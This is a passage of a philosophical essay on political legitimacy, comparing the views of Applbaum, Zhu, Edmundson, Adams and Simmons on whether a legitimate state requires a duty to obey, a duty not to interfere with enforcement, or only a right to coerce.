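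The contradiction disappears if the states' obligation to keep the law is prima facie, because the danger of a massacre could have outweighed it. So Kosovo doesn't give Applbaum an independent argument against the duty to obey. It is also a less natural example than the woman in the park, because the police could arrest her, whereas three members of NATO could veto any Security Council sanctions against them.

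Applbaum also discusses how a good law can forbid a right act. Between the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995 and the bombing of Yugoslavia, the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, warned against letting each state judge for itself when to intervene. He asked whether everyone would then have to accept Hitler's excuse that he was protecting the Sudeten Germans. Applbaum replies that they wouldn't, because a state that judges its own case can judge it wrongly, and others can then condemn it, just as a court can reject a false claim of self-defence.

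But he accepts that people who write rules must allow for bad judgement and bad faith. If governments would often abuse a rule that let them intervene without the Security Council's approval, that may be a good reason not to adopt it. It doesn't show that a government acts wrongly when it really is preventing a massacre. Similarly, a traffic code has no exception for empty roads because drivers would sometimes miss a cyclist without lights. The legislature can be right to leave out the exception even when a particular driver correctly judges that the road is empty.

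Applbaum also denies that a legitimate state is by definition immune from outside interference. It has a power over its own subjects, but this implies nothing about what other states may do. Zhu disagrees. He argues that equals cannot change one another's moral position, so an outside state could change a legitimate state's position only if it were its superior, and no political body is superior to a legitimate state. His claim about equals looks false, since a woman who forgives a friend's debt changes what the friend owes her, although neither is above the other. And even if other states can't alter a legitimate state's rights, it doesn't follow that those rights include a claim against being invaded. Zhu himself says that such a claim differs from an immunity.

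### Zhu's two objections

Zhu has more success against the argument from civil disobedience. Applbaum knows that other philosophers believe in prima facie duties, but he thinks there are none. On his account, the grounds for a duty can be outweighed, but not a duty itself. If the needs of the hungry outweigh every reason for obeying the council, the woman in the park has no duty to obey it. Zhu shows that Applbaum's case against the traditional view depends on this claim, because without it a legitimate state's subjects can have a duty to obey and still be justified in disobeying.

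Applbaum gives two reasons for the claim. One comes from Raz, who thinks that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the reasons for and against the action, so that people no longer have to weigh them. The other is that calling a duty "outweighed" wrongly suggests that the duty first existed and then something unforeseen defeated it. Applbaum thinks the exceptions were part of the duty from the start.

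Zhu answers the first with Raz's own words. Raz says people may justifiably refuse an arbitrator's decision if important new evidence turns up, so he can't think every authoritative directive is conclusive. In Zhu's example, a doctor orders a nurse to inject a patient, but on the ward the nurse sees new symptoms that contradict the diagnosis. He reports back to the doctor and doesn't give the injection. The order has lost its force, but the doctor still has authority over the nurse.

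Zhu answers the second reason by arguing that duties are supposed to make decisions simpler. If the nurse had to weigh every relevant reason to find out whether he had a duty, he would already know what to do by the time he found out, and the idea of a duty would be useless to him. This is not quite right, because we also use the idea to decide what we can demand of other people and what to blame them for. Zhu admits that the objection isn't decisive and that both accounts of duty can probably explain apparent conflicts. But he doesn't need to win this dispute, because anyone who reasonably believes in prima facie duties can reject Applbaum's claim that the traditional view rules out justified civil disobedience.

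The other objection is that Applbaum's view contains more than a power. Zhu imagines a democratic legislature that taxes cats slightly more heavily than dogs. If democratic decisions have moral weight, cat owners may have a duty to pay, even though the legislature had a duty not to pass such an unfair tax. The legislature would then have the power to bind them but not the liberty to use it. The liberty to enforce a law is separate from both. Applbaum defines legitimacy as a power to "create and enforce" rules, and adds a duty not to resist enforcement in certain ways. Zhu counts four elements in this account: a liberty to make law, a power to change people's moral position by making it, a liberty to enforce it, and a claim that people not interfere with enforcement.

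Part of this is a complaint about wording. Applbaum says in the working paper that lawmakers may have the authority to enact an unjust law and still be morally prohibited from enacting it. But the claim against interference is a real difficulty, because he criticises his rivals for putting into the concept of legitimacy what they should have argued for on moral grounds. He supports the claim against interference by arguing that a permission to punish would be futile if people could resist in any way they liked, which is a sensible reason but not an analysis of what "legitimate" means.

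Zhu rejects Applbaum's standards and acknowledges that this objection works only by them, and that the rival views would fail by them too. A defender of the power-liability view could therefore accept the objection and keep her view. She would say openly that a legitimate state has a power, some liberties and a limited claim, and argue for each separately. The driver would still be liable to the fine, and would still have a duty not to forge the document if the argument for that duty is good.

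### Does Applbaum's own theory support a duty to obey?

The theory in Applbaum's book makes it harder to separate legitimacy from a duty to obey. As Lefkowitz explains it, a government rules its citizens legitimately only if it realises and protects their freedom over time, is itself a *free group agent*, and counts them as members of that group. A group of people is an agent when shared plans, representatives or procedures enable it to consider reasons, make choices and act on them, and it is free if no one else dominates it. People can be members because they consent, because fair play requires it, or because they need to belong in order to pursue something they cannot give up. When such a group rules its members, they are in a sense ruling themselves.

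If the driver belongs to the group that made the traffic code, she is rather like someone who breaks the rules of her own club. It would be strange for her to think of them only as rules that other people may enforce against her. The philosopher Kjartan Mikalsen, who defends the traditional link between legitimacy and obedience, bases one of three challenges on this point. Applbaum (2024) answers all three in *Legitimacy Revisited*. Mikalsen argues that we can't work out what legitimacy entails without considering what justifies it, and that the theory of free group agency justifies it in a way that strongly supports a duty to obey. He also argues that a presumptive, or prima facie, duty can explain civil disobedience.

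Applbaum accepts that free group agency ordinarily supports a moral duty to obey. He doesn't regard this as a problem, because he intended his concept of legitimacy to be one that people with other moral theories could also use. He accepts that conceptual analysis can have substantive implications, but thinks it should not close open moral questions too early. Someone who thinks that legitimacy rests on protecting human rights, and that this creates no duty to obey, can share his concept of legitimacy but disagree with him about which states are legitimate.

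The concession makes the view less useful to people who doubt the duty to obey. Suppose that only free group agents rule legitimately, and that their members ordinarily have a duty to obey them. Then finding that a state's citizens ordinarily have no such duty is evidence that the state isn't a free group agent, and therefore that it isn't legitimate. Simmons could reach his anarchist conclusion this way without claiming that legitimacy *means* a right to obedience.

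Applbaum could answer that "ordinarily" allows exceptions. The dispute is about a general duty to obey, and the driver might have a duty to follow most of the traffic code but no duty to stop at this light in the middle of the night. A state could then be legitimate even though its citizens had no general duty to obey. But a defender of this answer needs to explain which laws bind and why, and that reopens most of the old argument about political obligation.

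Applbaum replies that Mikalsen's presumptive duty explains civil disobedience less clearly than the power-liability view does. This is a much weaker charge than the one in the working paper, where he argued that on Raz's account civil disobedience against a legitimate authority is never justified. The weaker charge is fair, because "She was right to break the law, and the court was right to fine her" is easier to understand if the law made her liable to the fine and left open what she should do. But an awkward explanation can be true, and people who think that the woman in the park owes the council at least an account of herself will prefer Mikalsen's.

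Applbaum gives equal importance to another distinction, between *felicitous* moral power and justified causal power. J. L. Austin called an utterance felicitous when it does what the speaker intends it to do, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. The judge's sentence seems to work this way. If he is an impostor, the clerk still may not take money from the driver's account, however much she deserved a fine. Wellman's passer-by is justified in taking a stranger's car for a rescue, but he doesn't exercise a power over the owner by pronouncing anything.

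This partly answers a worry of Lefkowitz's. He argues that if a legitimate government merely has the right to attach costs to certain acts, then an act's illegality gives citizens only a prudential reason not to do it. Rulers would be addressing their subjects as people who respond to incentives, which he finds hard to reconcile with the respect for moral agency in the rest of the book. A felicitous sentence is more than a cost, since a robber can impose costs too. But it changes what the clerk may do, which doesn't settle what the driver at the light should do. Unless she has some moral reason to stop, the law still gives her no reason to do so except to avoid a fine.

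Applbaum has shown that a person can call a court legitimate without implying that the driver had to stop, and he explains better than his critics do why the court may fine her anyway. His argument that defenders of a duty to obey can't make sense of civil disobedience fails if that duty is only prima facie. He also hasn't shown that people living under governments he considers legitimate are free of such a duty, since he thinks they ordinarily have one.

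### Brinkmann on legitimate acts

Matthias Brinkmann (2019), in *Legitimate Power without Authority*, also separates legitimacy from authority. He observes that earlier attempts to do so have had little influence on mainstream political philosophy. He offers the Transmission Model as an improved account of how political institutions can be legitimate without authority, and combines it with a deliberately thin moral position, the Moral Value View.

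Brinkmann's definition of legitimacy in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* is closer to the permission view than to Applbaum's. He applies the term to exercises of political power, which are legitimate if they are at least permissible. If the legislature had a duty not to pass the tax on cats, then passing it was impermissible and, on this definition, not a legitimate exercise of power. Collecting the tax might still be legitimate, for instance if it would be worse for each official to apply only the taxes he thought fair. For Applbaum, the legislature can do wrong in passing the tax and still exercise a legitimate power, so he doesn't need a separate justification for the officials who collect it.

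Brinkmann also argues that people of average ability can't always find out whether an exercise of power is legitimate, because injustice can make it illegitimate and injustice can be hard to detect. Applbaum still leaves the decision with each person. If the driver asked a higher authority whether the court was legitimate, she would first have to judge whether that authority was legitimate, so at some point she has to judge for herself. She might judge conscientiously and still be wrong about whether the officer may stop her.

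## What would a duty not to interfere with just institutions require?

Applbaum could not explain why the driver should not send the court a forged document without adding a duty not to resist punishment in certain ways. William Edmundson had already made a duty of this kind the core of legitimacy. In *Legitimate Authority Without Political Obligation* (1998), he argues that a state can be legitimate even if its subjects have no general duty to obey its laws, because they still have a duty to cooperate with the officials who administer those laws.

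His argument depends on a distinction between general laws, such as a traffic code, and *directives*, which officials give to particular people, usually to settle a dispute or deal with a breach of the law. Zhu quotes Edmundson's examples of directives: a sheriff at the door tells someone to be in court, a traffic officer signals a driver to pull over, and a judge orders someone to pay damages. Zhu describes these officials as applying the law, which means specifying what it requires of a particular person. They enforce it only when they coerce someone who disobeys, so the duty Edmundson has in mind begins before anyone uses force.

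On this view, the driver may pass the red light on the empty road but must stop for the officer. Passing the light doesn't interfere with anything an official is trying to do, but driving on after the officer signals prevents him from dealing with what she did. At the light, she can also rely on her own judgement that the road is empty. Once the officer signals, they may disagree about that, perhaps because he saw a cyclist she missed. If she drives off, she settles the disagreement in her own favour, and courts exist partly to stop people from doing that.

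The judge's sentence is also a directive, so she must pay the fine, and a forged document would mislead the court. All of her four acts except passing the light would therefore wrong the state. This is probably close to what most people think about her. It also answers the Stanford Encyclopedia's dilemma about whether she has a duty to pay. Edmundson can accept that she has part of the duty to obey and hold that a state needs only that part.

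He develops the view in his book *Three Anarchical Fallacies*. In *The Correlativity Thesis*, one of its chapters, he explains that every theory of legitimacy has a criterion, a central condition that a state must meet. It might be the ability to create political obligation, or a moral permission to coerce. His own criterion is the duty not to interfere. The next chapter, *Legitimate Political Authority* (1998), uses it to replace the three claims that cannot all be true with three that can:

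- A state is legitimate only if it *claims* to impose a general duty to obey and its subjects have a general duty not to interfere with enforcement.
- There may be no general duty to obey even a just state, but there is a general duty not to interfere with the administration of its laws.
- Some actual states are legitimate.

Both duties are prima facie. To restore the contradiction, a philosophical anarchist would have to hold that people who have not consented have no general duty to refrain from resisting an official's directive as such. Edmundson calls this claim the *Modest Lemma* and rejects it. The lemma is harder to believe than the claim that the driver may pass the light, because it implies that someone who ignores a just court's summons need not have wronged the court.

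### Adams on the right to function

In *Institutional Legitimacy*, Adams starts from institutions in general rather than from states. People now ask whether the European Union, international courts and the World Trade Organization are legitimate, although none of them rules quite as a state does. Adams thinks that to judge any institution's legitimacy is to judge whether we must allow it to carry on or may use coercion to stop it. On this view, legitimacy is nothing more than a right to function without coercive interference.

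Adams begins with what Buchanan calls the *metacoordination problem*. Institutions help people coordinate by giving them shared rules and signals. But people disagree about which goods to pursue, which of them matter most, which institutions would achieve them, and when an institution has become so bad that it would be better to start again. If everyone supported only the institutions they thought best and obstructed the others, none could last long enough to do much good. So people need to coordinate their attitudes to the institutions themselves. They can't rely on a shared conception of justice to do this, because they disagree about justice too. Adams concludes that they need a less demanding standard, and that legitimacy should include only what institutions need to function, since people would disagree about anything more.

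An institution functions when enough people accept roles in it and follow the rules that define those roles. Adams calls these people *insiders*. A university, for example, needs professors and students. Someone who forcibly stops them from acting in their roles prevents the university from functioning, so if the university is legitimate, everyone has a duty not to do that.

On this account, the duty not to interfere with an institution comes from the rights of its insiders, not from a duty to obey. Individuals generally have a right to associate with one another and to live by rules they accept, and an institution's right against interference depends on theirs. An institution can lose that right much as a person can, by seriously wronging others. Adams thinks the mob and the Ku Klux Klan have lost it because they use violence to get what they want. He thinks a golf club with a racist membership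 policy keeps its right, as does a company that makes ultraviolent films. People may condemn the club and protest outside it, but they may not physically keep its members from meeting.

An institution can also do wrong without losing its right to function. Philosophers call this a *right to do wrong*, which is a right not to be forcibly stopped from acting wrongly. Adams thinks institutions need this right because they make mistakes when they attempt difficult things, and they could achieve little if every mistake entitled people to stop them. How much wrong this right protects depends on the institution's goals, so a state that is necessary for something morality requires has more leeway than a golf club.

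Such a weak standard probably would not secure much agreement. Someone who thinks that taxation is robbery will think that the tax office violates rights on an enormous scale, and may conclude that he is free to obstruct it. Adams allows that readers may disagree with his judgements about particular institutions, but says that they still accept the point of asking whether those institutions have lost their rights. But people who want to coordinate have to agree on the answer.

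States are harder to fit into this account than clubs because they coerce people who never accepted their rules. An officer's freedom to join the police doesn't explain why he may stop a driver who hasn't joined anything. Adams agrees that coercion violates rights unless something justifies it, so he holds that a state must at least be necessary for a morally mandatory goal. He adds that a modern state probably needs some authority to determine when its officials may coerce people. This authority could be much narrower than the authority that states claim.

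Adams then looks for reasons why enforcement doesn't wrong particular people. Public officials, for example, have often promised to obey, and other people may be subject to the limited kind of authority Raz describes. Reasons like these can't support a general duty to obey, because they apply to different people and different laws. But together they may mean that a state violates few enough rights to be legitimate. Adams reports a growing consensus among philosophers that nearly all existing states are illegitimate, with the possible exception of a few Scandinavian ones. He thinks many may be legitimate, though most of them have no claim to general obedience.

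He also argues that a legitimate state never needs more than non-interference. Every theory of legitimacy, he says, requires that most citizens voluntarily comply with most laws most of the time. A state without such support would need so much force that it would endanger its citizens' rights, and would therefore be illegitimate. So any legitimate state already has the support it needs. This may be true, but only because support is a condition of legitimacy, and it doesn't settle whether citizens may withdraw their support.

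### Six ways to go against a state

Edmundson and Adams agree about the driver at the light, but their definitions give different results for less visible ways of obstructing a court. Neither goes through the six acts below, so these results are inferences. Adams deliberately leaves open what his right involves for a state, and the right-hand column is based on a literal reading of "coercive". "Not forbidden" means only that this duty doesn't forbid the act.

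| Act | Duty not to interfere with good-faith administration | Duty not to interfere coercively |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless breach | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Resisting arrest | Forbidden, whether by force or by flight | Forbidden only if it involves force or threats |
| Forging evidence | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Bribing a judge | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Tax evasion | Forbidden if it involves lying to officials or ignoring their demands | Not forbidden |
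| Mass non-compliance | Not forbidden unless people ignore directives or try to swamp the courts | Not forbidden, and may end the state's legitimacy |

Bribery is the most awkward case for Adams. A woman who bribes a judge doesn't coerce anyone, and the judge may take the money gladly. But a court whose judges sell their verdicts isn't functioning as a court, even if nobody uses force against an official. Adams restricts the duty to coercive interference because one firm is allowed to drive another out of business by competing with it. A different restriction would allow for this just as well, while still forbidding a firm to pay its rival's accountant to falsify the books.

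Adams could accept this change. His premise is that legitimate institutions may demand whatever they need to function, and courts need honest judges at least as much as physical safety. He also says that the right to function may give a particular institution further rights, depending on how it works. He mentions Edmundson's duty as one plausible account of what people owe a state, and if he adopted that duty, the two columns would be almost the same.

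Tax evasion is a difficult case for Edmundson. A man who never files a return breaks a general law, which requires people to declare their income, but he doesn't obstruct any official until the tax office writes to him. His sister files a false return, which interferes with the law's administration by deceiving the officials who carry it out. Only she has breached a duty not to interfere, although they owe the same amount and other taxpayers have to make up for both of them. Fairness to those taxpayers explains what is wrong with evasion better than that duty does. Edmundson can still accept that the brother does wrong, but he has to give a different reason why.

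Mass non-compliance raises a more serious problem. Suppose half the drivers in a town start ignoring red lights, but all pull over when an officer signals. Each does only what the driver on the empty road did. Yet the police can't signal to everyone, and the court soon has a backlog of several years. Together the drivers have made the traffic code impossible to administer, though none has disobeyed an official. If Edmundson replied that the duty also covers what people do jointly, each driver would have some duty to help keep the number of breaches down, and on most roads that would be hard to distinguish from a duty to stop at the light.

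For Adams, a state loses its legitimacy when most of its citizens no longer support it. So if enough people stopped complying, they would not violate the state's right to function, because it would no longer have one. This is strange if the state is just and its citizens have merely become lazy. Adams can reply that people may have a duty to join or create an institution that needs more than non-interference, but he insists that this duty comes from justice and not from the institution's legitimacy. The lazy citizens could then be doing wrong, but his theory of legitimacy wouldn't explain why.

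Zhu thinks widespread defiance is unlikely in any case. He expects most people to be decent and usually keep the law for moral reasons, and he thinks a state that enforces its laws effectively can deter most of the others. He admits he has no solid evidence for this. His claim is plausible for laws against murder and theft, which nearly everyone has their own reasons to follow, but less so for small taxes and traffic rules on empty roads.

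### Where would the duty come from?

Zhu also asks why people who have no duty to obey the law should have a duty not to interfere with its enforcement. He would happily accept the duty if someone gave him a good answer.

A person can consistently have a duty not to interfere with an institution without having a duty to obey it. A visitor to a hospital need not follow the dietary advice on its posters, but she may not hide the nurses' charts. This shows only that the duty is possible. Edmundson claims little more in *Conclusion* (1998), the final chapter of his book, where he writes that he has given some reasons to think the duty exists, but that a proof "would require further moral argument."

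In *More Than Obligation*, a review of the book, Klosko (1999) identifies Edmundson's reasons as utility and necessity. Both seem to support a duty not to interfere better than they support a duty to obey. A driver who runs a red light may harm nobody, but if she flees from the officer, he has to chase her or give up. A state can survive much minor law-breaking as long as people answer to its courts when it matters, but it could hardly survive if they didn't.

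But some interference is as harmless as passing the light. If the driver's forged document is good enough, nobody will notice it, and the town will lose only one small fine. Necessity doesn't rule this out either, because a state needs most people to submit to its officials most of the time, not everyone all of the time. So the appeal to utility and necessity doesn't rule out careful forgery, just as it didn't rule out carefully passing the light. Forgery is wrong because it is a kind of lying, but that would make it wrong whoever received the document, whether or not the state was legitimate.

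Edmundson also argues that law is not essentially coercive, which he thinks makes it easier to believe in a duty not to resist. Klosko replies that the state limits people's liberty whether or not this counts as coercion, and has to justify doing so. His reply seems right. If the clerk takes money from the driver's account, she will want to know why he may do so, and the fact that he didn't coerce her does little to explain it.

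Zhu gives a possible ground in a note. He imagines a group of law professors who write their own book of rules, which is more just than the state's law. He thinks they would still be wrong to enforce it, because a legitimate state has a right to be the only body that makes, applies and enforces law. Its subjects must accept this monopoly because they have a natural duty not to interfere with just governance, at least if the state needs the monopoly to govern well. The state doesn't create their duty to accept the monopoly by demanding it.

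If people have this natural duty, it presumably forbids more than setting up rival laws. A litigant who bribes a judge interferes with just governance at least as much as a professor who fines his neighbours under his own rules. Yet Zhu holds that subjects may be at liberty to defy enforcement. He could reply that a single act of defiance leaves the state able to govern, whereas competing enforcers would cause chaos, but one professor with one victim would not cause chaos either. Zhu therefore seems to have answered his own question, and he needs to explain why the answer doesn't count against his more permissive view.

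A related ground is John Rawls's natural duty of justice, which requires people to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a duty to maintain just legal systems among the proposed grounds of political obligation. Rawls's duty is too strong for Edmundson's purposes because it includes compliance. He could keep only a weaker part of it, a duty not to damage institutions that justice requires. This would also weaken Simmons's objection that such duties don't tie anyone to a particular state. The weaker duty applies to every just state, which is acceptable because people shouldn't bribe judges even in countries they have never visited. But it better explains why the driver may not bribe the judge than why she must pull over, because pulling over requires her to act, and only for certain officers.

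The insiders' rights that Adams appeals to have a similar limit. They explain why she may not hit the officer, who has a right to do his job without violence, but not why she may not drive away from him.

### Does the duty grow back into obedience?

It is unclear how much Edmundson's duty requires. Both the article and the book describe it as a duty not to interfere, but the article's abstract calls it a duty to cooperate, which can require more. When the police arrest protesters at a sit-in, some go limp and have to be carried away. They don't fight or run, but they don't cooperate either. The driver might likewise refuse to pay her fine but leave her bank account where the clerk can find it. That is probably enough if she only has to avoid interfering, but if she has to cooperate, she must pay because the judge told her to.

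Lefkowitz (2004), in *Legitimate political authority and the duty of those subject to it*, reads the duty in the stronger way, as a duty to obey officials when they apply the law in particular cases. He objects that Edmundson hasn't shown how this duty escapes anarchist criticisms of the duty to obey the law. Both duties are general and content-independent, and it isn't obvious that an order becomes more binding when an official addresses it to one person. If the driver hasn't consented to the legislature, she hasn't consented to the police either. Farris, a philosophical anarchist, denies that a single command from the state can create a duty to obey, and an officer's signal is as much a command as the traffic code is.

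Officials' orders can also be as pointless as a red light on an empty road. *Law and Orders* (Harmon 2023) describes how a Texas state trooper, Brian Encinia, stopped Sandra Bland in 2015. Bland, a Black Lives Matter activist, had some reason to think the stop was bogus. Encinia told her to put out her cigarette. She answered that she was in her own car and asked why she had to. Instead of explaining, he ordered her to get out. When she refused, he threatened to drag her out and to use a Taser on her, repeating that he was giving her "a lawful order." If people must obey officials regardless of what they order, Bland should have put out the cigarette because Encinia told her to. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has the same reason to doubt a content-independent duty to obey officials as to doubt a duty to stop at the red light.

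The best answer is to read Edmundson's duty literally, as a duty not to interfere. A traffic officer has to be able to stop the car, find out who is driving and write a ticket, and a driver who prevents this interferes with his work. He doesn't usually need her to put out a cigarette, and she doesn't interfere by asking why she should. So Bland could have kept her cigarette without violating the duty. But on this reading, what the duty requires depends partly on what an order is for, and drivers have to judge that for themselves.

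Drivers are often in a poor position to judge whether a police officer's order is lawful. New York's traffic law refers to an officer's "lawful order" without defining the term. Mooney (2020) quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who remarked that even the world's greatest legal expert couldn't know which orders were lawful, because this often depends on facts that only the police know. For example, the officer may smell petrol or be looking for a similar car. A driver who can't tell whether an order is lawful has good reason to comply and complain to a court afterwards. This is a reasonable policy in a state with honest courts, but the driver suffers for the officer's mistakes, and a later hearing can't always repair the harm, as when Sandra Bland was found dead in a jail cell three days after a traffic stop.

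Klosko objects that the duty might also expand into a full duty to obey if fairness were added to utility and necessity as grounds for it. Edmundson rejects fairness as a ground for obedience, although he calls it the strongest ground we are likely to have apart from consent and concedes that he has no knockdown argument against it. A theory that combined all three grounds would, like Edmundson's own, leave some objections unanswered.

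This is a good objection to the order in which Edmundson argues, because he holds theories of obedience to a higher standard than his own replacement. But fairness still supports the two duties to different degrees. A driver who flees the police relies on others to accept an inconvenience that she avoids, and the police must spend time chasing her. When she runs the light on the empty road, it is hard to say who bears a burden. Klosko's combined theory might therefore give her a strong duty to stop for the officer and a very weak one to stop at the light, which in practice is quite close to Edmundson's position.

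Lefkowitz's other objections concern Edmundson's view that a legitimate state must claim that its subjects have a general duty to obey, although the claim may be false. According to Lefkowitz, Edmundson defends this view by comparing the state's authority with *theoretical authority*, the kind that experts have, and wrongly assumes that the two are alike in the relevant respects. An encyclopedia can be an authority on birds even if some of its entries are wrong, but a man who falsely claims that his neighbour owes him rent doesn't acquire a right to any of it. Lefkowitz also finds it inconsistent for Edmundson to require the state to make its general claim sincerely while holding that it should sometimes make literally false claims about people's particular duties.

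Edmundson could avoid both objections by dropping, as Adams does, the requirement that a legitimate state make this claim. Adams points out that many religious leaders claim moral authority over all human beings, and that this violates nobody's rights as long as they don't force anyone to follow them. He thinks the main problem with states is that they back their claims with force. Farris would disagree, since he thinks a state wrongs people merely by claiming to bind them. But if the driver has a duty to stop for the officer, it is hard to see why that duty should depend on whether the state also claims, falsely, that she had to stop at the light.

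### Officials who apply unjust laws

Edmundson limits the duty to just states and to officials who act in good faith. If a judge has taken a bribe from the other side, a litigant who refuses to attend the hearing doesn't breach the duty, because the judge isn't acting in good faith. But a state that is just on the whole can still have some unjust laws, and honest officials can apply them.

The duty gives a plausible result when the injustice is moderate. A woman who serves soup in a park where the council has forbidden it may continue until the police arrive, but then she should let them arrest her. She can break the law without interfering with its administration. Many people think of civil disobedience this way, and Edmundson can explain it without supposing that she had a duty to obey the council.

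The duty not to interfere does less well with severe injustice. In 1850 the United States Congress passed a law that required federal marshals to help return people who had escaped from slavery. A marshal could carry out this law honestly and even reluctantly. Families who hid fugitives and lied to him interfered with his work, but hardly anyone now thinks they wronged him or his government. Edmundson can say that a country with slavery was not a just state, but a much better state could pass one law that is nearly as bad, and its officials could apply it in good faith.

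One way to deal with this is to make the duty depend on what the law says. Zhu holds that a legitimate liberal state has no liberty to make, apply or enforce egregiously unjust laws, or laws that clearly contradict core liberal ideals, such as a law that forbids women to apply for PhD programmes. It may enforce moderately unjust laws, such as an affirmative action law that is meant to serve liberal ideals but in practice treats some disadvantaged groups unfairly. If the duty not to interfere had the same limits, people would have no such duty towards an official enforcing the ban on women's applications. The other way is to say that they have a prima facie duty not to obstruct him, but that the injustice outweighs it.

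The first answer is much better for the families who hid fugitives, because an outweighed duty might have left them owing the marshal an explanation. The choice is harder for less terrible laws, because people will often disagree about whether a law is moderately or egregiously unjust. Such disagreement led Adams to look for a weaker standard than justice. His own view has the advantage here that a state can lose its right against one sort of interference without losing its right to function, so people who obstruct a single cruel law need not treat the whole state as illegitimate.

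Jason Brennan goes further in a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, arguing that a government's legitimacy is irrelevant to whether people may defend themselves against its agents. On his view, officials who commit severe injustices have no special claim to deference. This is easy to accept when an officer is beating a prisoner who has done nothing. It is less convincing when an officer is making an ordinary arrest under a law that he and the suspect consider fair but a passer-by thinks monstrous. If the passer-by pulls the suspect free, he substitutes his own judgement for the court's, and even if he is right about the law, another passer-by could be just as confident and wrong.

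## Does a legitimate state need a duty to obey after all?

A passer-by who pulls a suspect away from an officer puts his own judgement in place of the court's on one occasion. Suppose he also opens a court in his garage, writes a traffic code that he thinks is better than the official one, and fines his neighbours when they break it. Almost everyone would say that he may not do this in a country with decent courts. In a 2005 reply to Buchanan, which Zhu quotes, Simmons argues that only a duty to obey can explain why it is wrong for people to compete with their authorities or to refuse political association with those around them. Simmons doesn't believe that people generally have this duty, but he argues that a state could not have the special standing we call legitimacy unless they did. This is the strong legitimacy thesis.

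### Good states and rightful ones

This argument relies on a distinction that Simmons (1999) draws in *Justification and Legitimacy* between two ways of assessing a state. To *justify* the state is to answer the anarchist, who says that no state is morally acceptable or worth having, by showing that some feasible kind of state is morally permissible and that people have good reason to prefer it to any feasible life without one. Legitimacy concerns the rights a particular state has over a particular person, which justification leaves open. Simmons defines it as a complex right to be the only one who imposes binding duties on the subjects, to have them comply, and to coerce them if they don't. A state has this right over each person separately, so it could be legitimate for the driver and illegitimate for the woman next door.

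The American philosopher Robert Nozick, for example, justified a minimal state, which does little more than protect people and their property, by describing how one could arise without violating anyone's rights. Simmons points out that, on Nozick's own view, such a state would still lack legitimacy if an invader imposed it by force, because legitimacy depends on how the state actually arose.

Simmons also compares states with businesses. An insurance company may be honest, efficient and charitable, and its existence may be a very good thing, but it can't bill a woman who never bought a policy. States can do many things that companies can't, such as suppressing violence, but Simmons thinks their usefulness gives them no more right to enrol unwilling people. Both states and companies may defend themselves against people who try to wreck them, but someone who merely stays out isn't doing that.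 If a state could not survive without forcing unwilling people to take part, Simmons accepts the hard conclusion that this is an argument against its right to force them.

Immanuel Kant held that people can't securely enjoy their rights except under shared laws, so anyone who lives beside others and stays outside the state injures them by making them insecure. If so, whatever justifies the state also gives it rights over everyone it governs. Simmons replies that a person who openly declines membership and respects other people's rights is only a slight threat to a society that already has police and courts, and surely less of one than its own criminals. This reply is convincing about a hermit but less convincing about a tenth of the people in a city, because each of them would decide for themselves which debts and boundaries to recognise.

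Even if Simmons is right about the insurance company, the comparison gives little support to the strong legitimacy thesis. The company can't make the woman owe it a premium, but it can't take the premium from her bank account either. So the comparison counts against a right to coerce as much as against a right to be obeyed, and it doesn't show that a state with a right to coerce must also have a right to be obeyed.

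Simmons objects that weaker ideas of legitimacy, such as Ladenson's, make justifying a state too similar to showing that it is legitimate. Zhu asks why the two have to differ so much. Ladenson could agree that nobody gains a right to use force by handing out benefits people never asked for. He would then need a further argument for the state's right to coerce, but that argument wouldn't have to establish a duty to obey.

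### Competing with the state

The competition argument is meant to show why the distance must be so large. Zhu answers it with what he calls a permissive conception of legitimacy, on which a legitimate state has

- a liberty to make law, within limits, and to apply it to particular people,
- a moral power to remove, by issuing a law, its subjects' claim that it not coerce them,
- a liberty to enforce the law, which it gains by using that power, and
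- a claim-right to be the only one in its territory that has the other three.

In Zhu's account, the power is meant to explain the liberty to enforce. By passing the traffic code, the legislature took away the driver's claim not to be fined for running a red light, but it didn't give her a duty to stop at the light, to pull over or to pay. Zhu combines Ladenson's liberty with a power like Applbaum's but leaves out Applbaum's duty not to resist.

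Zhu answers Simmons by appealing to the state's monopoly. He distinguishes two ways of competing with a state. The driver competes over whether she has to obey, and the man in the garage competes over who makes and enforces the law. Zhu thinks a state can tolerate the first kind of competition, because people have other reasons to keep the law and the state can still punish them, but that the second is likely to end in chaos. The duty that corresponds to the state's monopoly forbids the garage court, but a driver could run a red light every night without violating it.

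Simmons's own definition of legitimacy helps Zhu. In a footnote, Simmons separates the state's exclusive right to impose and enforce duties, which corresponds to other people's obligation not to do either, from its right to be obeyed, which corresponds to political obligation. If these are different rights, the first explains what is wrong with the garage court, and the second isn't needed. Zhu also noticed the footnote, and thinks Simmons overlooked its importance because he was so concerned with obedience.

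Zhu doesn't answer the other half of Simmons's claim, about people who decline political association. A woman who ignores the state, pays no tax, and settles quarrels with her friends through an arbitrator they all trust is not trying to rule anyone, so the state's monopoly gives her no reason to act differently. But this is a problem for Zhu only if the woman acts wrongly by staying out, and Simmons's comparison with the insurance company was meant to show that she doesn't.

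Zhu derives the duty to accept the state's monopoly on force from the natural duty not to interfere with just governance, but he may not need that natural duty to condemn the garage court. The legislature took away people's claims against coercion by the state, but not their claims against coercion by anyone else. A man who fines his neighbours from his garage therefore wrongs *them*, much as a robber would. These claims would account for most of the state's monopoly even if nobody owed the state anything.

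They don't account for all of it. Suppose three hundred households agree to accept the garage court and no other, and stand together at the end of their street when the police arrive. The court coerces only people who have agreed to it. On the permissive conception, each household may also be at liberty to resist the police. Yet these households have set up a rival state in a much fuller sense than one man with a rule book has. To say that they act wrongly, Zhu has to fall back on the natural duty, and they interfere with just governance most obviously by keeping the police out.

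Zhu accepts a duty not to interfere with enforcement, at least when people resist together and on a scale that matters. This is consistent with his view, since he never denied that subjects have moral duties that the state didn't create. But he can't easily treat the monopoly as part of what legitimacy is and non-interference as an optional addition, because both come from the same natural duty, and this brings him close to Edmundson.

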